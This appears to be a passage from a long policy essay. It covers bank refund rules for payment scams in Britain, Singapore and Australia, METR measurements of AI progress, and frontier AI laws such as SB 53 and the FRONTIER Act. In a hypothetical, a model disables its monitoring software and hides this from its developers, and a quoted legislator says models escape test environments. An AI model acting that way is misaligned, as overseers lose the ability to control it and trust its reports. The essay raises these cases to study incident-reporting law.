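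Victims now get more of their money back. By Frontier Economics' measure, firms refunded 54% of lost money before the rule and 65% afterwards. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88%, or £316 million over the first 18 months. Its figure is higher because it leaves out claims that fall outside the rule, such as those for payments made through a cryptocurrency exchange.

It is harder to say whether fraud has fallen. Frontier Economics estimates that, after seasonal adjustment, the value of scams over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the rule's first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent, so the drop was not simply due to fewer payments. But the banks' trade association reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Payment Expert, 2026).

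Much of the disagreement comes from using different dates. UK Finance (2026), the trade association, explains in its reply to the evaluation that it counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. UK Finance's 2025 total would therefore include the losses of someone who put money into a fake fund in early 2024, before the rule, and discovered the fraud in 2025. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so the payment date is better for testing a rule that began in October 2024. But to make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, about 80% of the value in the earlier period. It therefore cannot yet tell whether the rule reduced investment scams, which are among the most costly. UK Finance's total also includes business and international payments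 that the rule does not cover.

Even for the scams it covers, the rule does not account for all of the fall in losses, which had begun before it took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) puts losses at £145 million in the first half of 2024, down 18%. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of APP cases fell by 20% over 2024, which UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and more aware customers. The regulator had settled the rule in December 2023, so some banks may have been preparing for it, but their existing programs might have produced some of the fall anyway.

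The differences between firms are the best evidence that the rule helped. The five firms that had received the most stolen money, relative to all the payments they received, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve at all. Greater public awareness should have lowered rates more evenly across firms. One firm not covered by the old code told Frontier Economics that the new liability had led its chief executive to lead a review, after which it introduced machine-learning models and holds on risky payments. Its losses were about 50% below forecast.

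This pattern is still weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, and those with poor controls had more obvious things to fix. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The rule probably caused part of the fall, but this evidence is not enough to tell how much.

The rule's effect on total fraud is even less certain. Reported losses from international APP scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Payments to scammers through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the wider growth of cryptocurrency must explain some of the increase.

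The rule also costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention, claims and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, the figure in the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. A broader calculation in the evaluation adds £18 million for scams that are slow to surface and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international losses, giving a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics think the true benefit is probably positive, because online payments and AI would have increased fraud without the rule. They may be right, but they could not measure that increase.

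Banks had worried that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign of this, since firms reject only about 3% of claims for lack of care. That rate is weak evidence on its own, because banks say the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. A January 2025 survey is better evidence, as it found that only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed. People who don't know about the refunds are unlikely to take more risks because of them.

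### Singapore and Australia look for a broken duty

In Singapore the woman would get nothing under the Shared Responsibility Framework, because she sent the money herself. The framework covers *unauthorized* transactions that result from phishing, according to *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023) from IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator. In a typical case, a victim would type her bank password into a fake website and the thief would then empty her account.

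Singapore's framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It gives banks and phone companies specific duties, such as alerting customers to outgoing payments and filtering scam text messages. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) describes a "waterfall" for allocating losses. The bank pays if it broke any of its duties. If only the phone company broke a duty, the phone company pays. If neither did, the victim bears the loss. A Singaporean bank can therefore avoid paying by carrying out its specified duties. British banks have to refund victims even when the banks have made no mistake, so they gain from any measure that stops a scam, including one no regulator has thought of.

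Scam losses in Singapore rose from S$651.8 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, then fell to S$913.1 million in 2025, the framework's first full year. In the first half of 2026 they were S$410.6 million, down 17.9% from the first half of 2025. Most of the latest fall came from scams that the framework does not cover. Losses from phishing, which it does cover, fell by S$20.4 million, while losses from fake job offers and from callers posing as officials fell by a combined S$71.2 million. The Singapore Police Force reports that victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of cases.

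The timing also makes it less clear that the framework reduced phishing losses. Losses were S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025, when the framework was already in force. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports a full-year total of S$39.9 million, so losses were only about S$10 million in the second half, and they stayed near that level in early 2026. If the framework caused the drop, it took about six months to do so. Banks may have needed time to adjust, or a few large cases may have inflated the earlier figure.

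Singapore was taking other measures at the same time. Police shut down tens of thousands of phone lines and scam websites, officials ordered Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, and in February 2026 the telecoms regulator limited each subscriber to ten postpaid SIM cards. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in a year. "Fake friend" calls, Singapore's closest category to the cloned grandson scam, fell from 1,052 to 353. Voice cloning was widely available throughout, so better software for criminals does not always lead to more successful scam calls. But nobody has separated the effects of these measures, and fake friend calls had already fallen in 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025).

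Online platforms pay no refunds under the framework, although scammers first approach 89% of victims through them. Singapore regulates them separately and issued stricter codes for messaging, social media and e-commerce services in August 2026. Ministers have proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that do not comply.

Australia covers banks, phone companies and some digital platforms under one scheme. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025, and the government designated these businesses in May 2026. They must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face lawsuits from victims and penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, but firms had to join the free complaints service by 1 September 2026, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC,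 the regulator responsible for banks.

An Australian victim who lost A$8,000 after that date would have to show that one of the companies had failed in its duties, which might be difficult without access to their records. The government has proposed automatic refunds only for verified losses below A$3,000. According to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* (2025), the November 2025 proposals left out dating apps and online marketplaces. Romance scammers often find victims on dating apps.

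Nobody can yet say whether the Australian scheme reduces losses. The baseline is losses of at least A$2.03 billion in 2024, a figure that ANAO, the national audit office, takes from the competition regulator. The new duties cannot directly cause any fall in losses before March 2027, although companies may act early, as British banks seem to have done. Older laws can also help reduce losses. ASIC has already won an A$35 million penalty against a bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* (2026).

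### Catching scammers or blocking their channels

Prosecution punishes the wrongdoer and can break up an organization that would otherwise cheat thousands more people. Lawyers also have a reason to make someone other than the wrongdoer liable. Under the *least cost avoider* principle, liability for a harm should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. a16z accepts the principle but warns against applying it bluntly to AI developers, who might cripple useful products to avoid lawsuits. Britain's rule applies it to banks. The woman's bank could have delayed an unusual payment to an account she had never used, even though it was not the one that deceived her.

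Banks reply that the principle applies to other companies too. About 66% of British APP cases start online and 17% through telecoms networks, according to the UK Finance announcement in Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement has little financial reason to remove it if a bank covers the loss. This is a good argument for sharing the cost more widely, as Australia plans to do, but not for exempting banks, since the receiving bank is often the only company with a direct relationship with the mule.

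Prosecutors can do little about scammers they cannot reach, and the Singapore Police Force say that people based overseas carry out most scams against Singaporeans. In Singapore, police investigated more than 2,900 money mules and scammers in the first half of 2026 and had charged at least 470. Singapore has punished some scam offenses with caning since 30 December 2025, which is too late to explain the 18% fall in losses that year. Caning also does not reach the organizers abroad.

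International operations are the main answer to this problem, and they have grown. In a joint operation in the first half of 2026, ten members of FRONTIER+ arrested 3,000 people and seized about S$207 million from over 101,000 frozen accounts. The arrest total does not distinguish the people who run scam centers from the mules, whom organizers can replace. Diplomatic pressure under the American order might do more where local officials protect the centers, but its effect would depend on how much those governments value American aid, trade and visas.

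Anonymity hinders banks less than detectives, because a bank can close the account receiving the money without knowing who made the scam call. A scammer can use a false number and a cloned voice, but the money still has to go into an account, and the bank knows the name under which it was opened. In a trial in Singapore, police gave banks the details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

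Getting money back depends more on acting quickly than on establishing identities. Even in Britain, where the sending and receiving banks both have a direct interest in recovering the money, sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, so firms bear most of the cost of refunds. Singapore's police say they "recovered" more than S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026, but they use the word for money frozen, not returned. Stopping a payment is better than trying to recover it. Singapore's police also report that warning people in the middle of a scam prevented at least S$127.1 million in further losses, based on an estimate of what victims would otherwise have sent.

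Criminals also change their methods. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over, because gold is harder for the authorities to track. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that cases of scammers impersonating officials rose by 123.6% in 2025, even as total scam cases fell. Impersonation cases declined in 2026, but losses from business email compromise nearly tripled. These increases might have happened anyway, so they do not prove that blocking one method caused another to grow.

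Displacement weakens the case for protecting a single channel, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. Even if Britain's refund rule had caused the entire rise in international scams, that rise would offset a little over half of the measured domestic reduction. A new method may also be worse for criminals. For example, someone has to collect a gold bar in person, which is slower than a bank transfer and gives the police someone to arrest. Regulators can also extend a rule to the new route, but extending refunds to cryptocurrency would be difficult because the receiving wallet may not belong to a regulated company.

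### Rules that do not depend on AI

Most of the measures with any evidence behind them work the same way whether or not the scammer used AI. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, close a money mule's account or refund the victim without finding out whether the voice on the phone was real. SIM card limits and checks on advertisements also work without that information. Fraud prosecutions and Executive Order 14390 apply equally to a cloned voice and a human mimic. The weakness in the statistics therefore matters less for these measures, since a refund rule can be worth having even if AI's true share of losses is far from the FBI's 4.3%.

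The AI-specific rules are narrower. The FCC's ruling closed a possible loophole in the law on robocalls, and consent checks could stop a criminal from using a particular cloning service. Extra penalties for AI-assisted fraud might deter a domestic offender who expects to be caught. None of these rules would have helped the woman if the caller had imitated a sobbing young man without AI.

AI can still strain general measures. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that UK Finance blames AI for a "lower barrier for entry" to fraud. If criminals can make ten times as many convincing calls, banks will have ten times as many payments to question. Banks' monitoring systems increasingly use machine learning too, but a customer who believes she is rescuing her grandson may ignore every on-screen warning. British banks have found that specialist staff often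 have to speak to such customers directly to "break the spell", and it is hard to expand this work as quickly as criminals can increase their calls.

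## Is AI capability rising faster than law can be made?

People are already losing money to fraud, so a rule requiring banks to refund them doesn't depend on a forecast. The case for putting duties on AI developers before severe harm occurs rests on its supporters' expectation that AI will gain dangerous abilities in less time than a legislature takes to pass a law and begin enforcing it. There is evidence on both how fast AI is advancing and how long it takes to make and enforce laws.

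### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes them much sooner.

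METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few very slow attempts.) An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time *t*, and the model's 50% horizon is *h*, the curve has this form:

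chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and *b* equal to 1, the chance is 80% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 64-hour task.

The tasks are self-contained, and software can usually check the answers. METR likens its human workers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's daily work. Performance also varies widely around the average. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

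In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Its estimates for later models are much longer but have very wide margins of error.

| Model | First set of tasks (95% interval) | Second set, from January 2026 (95% interval where available) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 5 min to 4 h 25 min) | 3 h 34 min |
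| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not calculated | About 12 h (5 h to 66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | Not calculated | At least 16 h |

Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, although the model was the same. (METR corrected an error in March 2026 that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.)

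The intervals are wider for the most capable models because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

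METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports secondhand, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The earlier warning about noise probably applies to the new tasks too, since few people can be paid to spend a week on a test.

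### Four months or seven?

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 figures put the doubling time at 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. These estimates mostly cover different periods, and the seven-month figure includes several slower early years, so they conflict less than they seem to.

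*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) bears on whether the faster rate is real. It reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias has not been tested.

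Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, a 30-minute task is barely harder than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Leading models crossed that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from measuring ability by task length. That can't explain the later growth, from a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 less than a year later, doubling about every three months. The doubling time would be two months if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were at the top of its interval, and five months if it were at the bottom.

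The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a second measure. It combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, giving more credit for success on harder ones. The scale's units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the release of GPT-5 and that of Astra in September 2026, the top score rose by about 15 points per year, in line with the rate since 2024.

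According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each five-point rise on the index has gone with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a rise of fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months. The agreement between the two measures is only partly reassuring, because the five-point rule comes from the same models as METR's chart, and both measures favor work that is easy to grade.

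### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations that ended in a political deal in December 2023. The rules applied to developers from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, 32 months after the deal and more than five years after the proposal.

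California took 23 months to get from its first bill on the safety of frontier models to a law in force. A state senator introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. Much of the delay came from disagreement over what the law should require, and better drafting would not have shortened that disagreement.

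The federal FRONTIER Act is still at an early stage. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and its sponsors introduced it separately in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, and ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was still unpublished. Obernolte hopes to pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Otherwise it lapses and must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain, while Lau and colleagues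 think the states may move faster.

Governments can act much faster when an existing law already covers the problem. The FCC could extend the robocall rules to AI voices within weeks because the 1991 statute already covered artificial voices. No comparable older statute requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, so officials who wanted such tests could not require them by reinterpreting existing law.

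### What a 24-month delay means

If a law takes 24 months, about what California needed, a time horizon that doubles every four months will double six times before the law applies, growing from one hour to 64. If it doubles every seven months, it will double about 3.4 times, growing from one hour to roughly 11. If the four-month doubling time is off by up to 10%, the 64-hour result could be anywhere from about 44 to about 102 hours.

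At either rate, models change a lot between the first draft of a law and the day it takes effect. If a bill lists dangerous tasks based on what current models can do, the list will probably be out of date by then.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a 64-fold increase in the horizon doesn't imply a 64-fold increase in danger. Some very harmful acts are quick, and many long tasks are harmless. In 2025 the leading model's horizon rose from about one hour in February to more than five in November, while losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% that year, in line with other recent years. Fraud also needs bank accounts, money mules and people who can be deceived, which a better model doesn't supply.

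Harm could also grow in jumps. Writing a scam email takes a person a few minutes, and models have been able to do it for years, so a longer horizon adds little. Breaking into a well-defended company might take an expert several days. A model with a one-hour horizon would nearly always fail at that, but one with a week-long horizon might often succeed. A long period in which better models caused little extra harm would therefore be weak evidence about the next model. A criminal who can easily retry may also accept a 50% success rate, which would be too low for a hospital.

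### The case that change will be slower

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists, make the best-known argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" is not a belittling word here, since they compare AI to electricity. They separate the invention of a method from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products by people and organizations, and argue that each step has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and other safety-critical institutions adopt new software slowly because mistakes are costly. About 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. (That estimate is now more than two years old.)

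If they are right, lawmakers have more time after a jump in test scores than the doubling figures imply, because most effects arrive only as people put the systems to use. I think this is persuasive about hospitals and most employers. It is less persuasive about criminals, who have no compliance departments to slow adoption, though the forum studies found that ordinary cybercriminals had also changed their business little. It is least persuasive about the AI companies, which adopt their own tools almost at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month.

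Those companies also provide the best evidence on how models perform outside benchmarks. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores would suggest task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. That gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at four months each. More seriously, he argues that the gap has been widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

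By contrast, OpenAI's own summary shows that between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The two accounts can both be true. Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. The 80% estimates are fragile because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But they fit Naam's figure, and suggest that the agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks while improving only slightly at completing short ones reliably.

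Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used rougher data to examine fields other than software, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

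Artificial general intelligence means AI that outperforms skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its arrival would be the wrong deadline for a safety law even if it were decades away, because a model could help someone build a weapon long before it reached that level.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

All these calculations assume a steady doubling time. It would shorten if AI did more and more of the work of building better AI, and some forecasters think this has started.

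Their main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers examined the company's data for 11 weeks and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the pace of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

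Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. METR estimates that the true speed-up is between 1.3 and 3. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

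The top ECI score among public models has risen at about the same rate since GPT-5 as before, with no sign of a doubling. But Anthropic's figures include models it had not released, so a recent speed-up might not yet appear in public scores.

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, the gains will not necessarily compound. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. If people must still choose what to try next, faster coding will eventually leave researchers waiting for those decisions, or for computers to run their experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but said it was not confident.

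In response to the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people worried about such risks, most of whom expect them to be a few years away. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

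Kokotajlo's group has a mixed forecasting record. Its original *AI 2027* scenario projected that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest measurement is about a week. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target that is also part of its pitch to investors.

A legislature can't wait for these forecasters to agree, and how much their disagreement matters depends on how long it takes to make a law. If the FRONTIER Act has to start again in January 2027 and moves at California's pace, it will take effect around December 2028. That is nine months after OpenAI's target date, and at least a year too late if Kokotajlo is right. If automated AI researchers did not arrive until 2050, even a law that took as long as Europe's would be in force about 18 years earlier.

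## What do rules for more powerful AI require, and what is known about their effects?

California and the European Union already have laws on frontier models in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws require developers to write and publish their procedures for handling severe risks, and to report serious incidents. EU officials can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, a standing power of that kind has only been proposed, in bills and outlines.

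### From promises to licenses

The mildest measure is a promise, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor might lose goodwill but would face no penalty.

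California's SB 53 turns promises into legal duties by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a frontier bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Representative Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute, which puts it at about the same point on the scale.

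The EU's AI Act is stricter. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand corrective measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

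The federal FRONTIER Act would add independent audits and emergency stops. An order to stop is useful only if the developer can carry it out, which the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to address. That bill, also from July 2026, would apply to certain developers, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). The bill could do little about open-weight models.

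Licensing requires the developer to show that a model is safe before anyone may use it, whereas an emergency stop requires officials to show that a model is dangerous before they can act. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, proposes licensing modeled on the supervision of national banks. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

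| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Main duties | Strongest power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Law, in force | Safety plan, release reports, incident reports | None; fines only |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | None; fines only |
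| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Safety plan, reports, independent audits | Suspension for 45 or 90 days, renewable |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Outline | Wider incident reports, audits of AI-led AI development | Full text unpublished |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Safety plan, reports, outside checks | Emergency authority to stop a model |
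| National AI Charter Act | Framework | Federal charter, government testing | Approval before release; shutdown by inspectors |

### One developer under California's law

Suppose a San Francisco company called Alder earned $800 million last year and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 applies to Alder because the training used more than 10^26 operations. Alder also has the full set of duties, as a "large" frontier developer, because it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

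Alder must first publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, Alder must review the plan every year, and it must cover national and international standards, independent assessments, internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. The plan deals with catastrophic risk, which includes only harm from a single incident. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis, lists among the causes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

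In June, Alder releases the model. By that day it must have published a report on the model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. If its plan promised that outside experts would first test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Alder released it before they had finished, Alder has broken the law, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own plan. If the plan had said only that Alder would use outside experts "where appropriate", the company probably wouldn't have broken the law.

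On 3 August, Alder's engineers discover that the model has switched off the software that monitors it and hidden the change from them. It did this during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, Alder has until 18 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. It would have 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Alder's lawyers argue about whether the risk has grown, and the company reports on 1 September, two weeks late. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million, about what Alder earns in eleven hours, for that violation.

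California's definition of an incident leaves out some alarming events. If thieves copied Alder's model weights, or Alder lost control of the model, the company would have to report it only if someone died or was injured. Representative Sara Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". California would count an escape only if it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model also deceived its developer in the way Alder's did.

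The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, would be an incident that the developer would have to report within 72 hours. The act's penalties are also larger because each day counts as a separate violation, so a two-week delay could cost Alder $14 million.

Neither law covers ordinary fraud. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic causes includes theft by false pretenses committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, but a single incident would have to cause more than $1 billion in losses. That exceeds the FBI's total for all AI-related crime in 2025.

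### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and report incidents. A *large* developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety plan, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year. A *very large* developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a government-licensed verifier.

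The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* distinguishes the auditor's job from the verifier's. If a company commits in its plan to testing each model for two weeks, the auditor checks whether it did. The verifier also judges whether two weeks is enough. Alder, with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would need only the auditor, although the government would set minimum requirements for its plan.

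The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. Since developers choose and hire their verifiers, a lenient one might attract more business. The bill's main safeguard against this is that a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

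The bill would apply a surprisingly permissive standard, defining acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition could allow a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. The developer and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while the victims might be people who never used the model. Regulators could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but developers could use the definition to argue against them.

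If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding of danger. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, after which the developer could challenge it in court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful disobedience would be a crime.

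No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This limit responds to LawAI's worry about improvised federal action, since companies would know in advance who could stop them and how to appeal. It would also leave the decision to one political appointee, who could ignore a verifier's warning.

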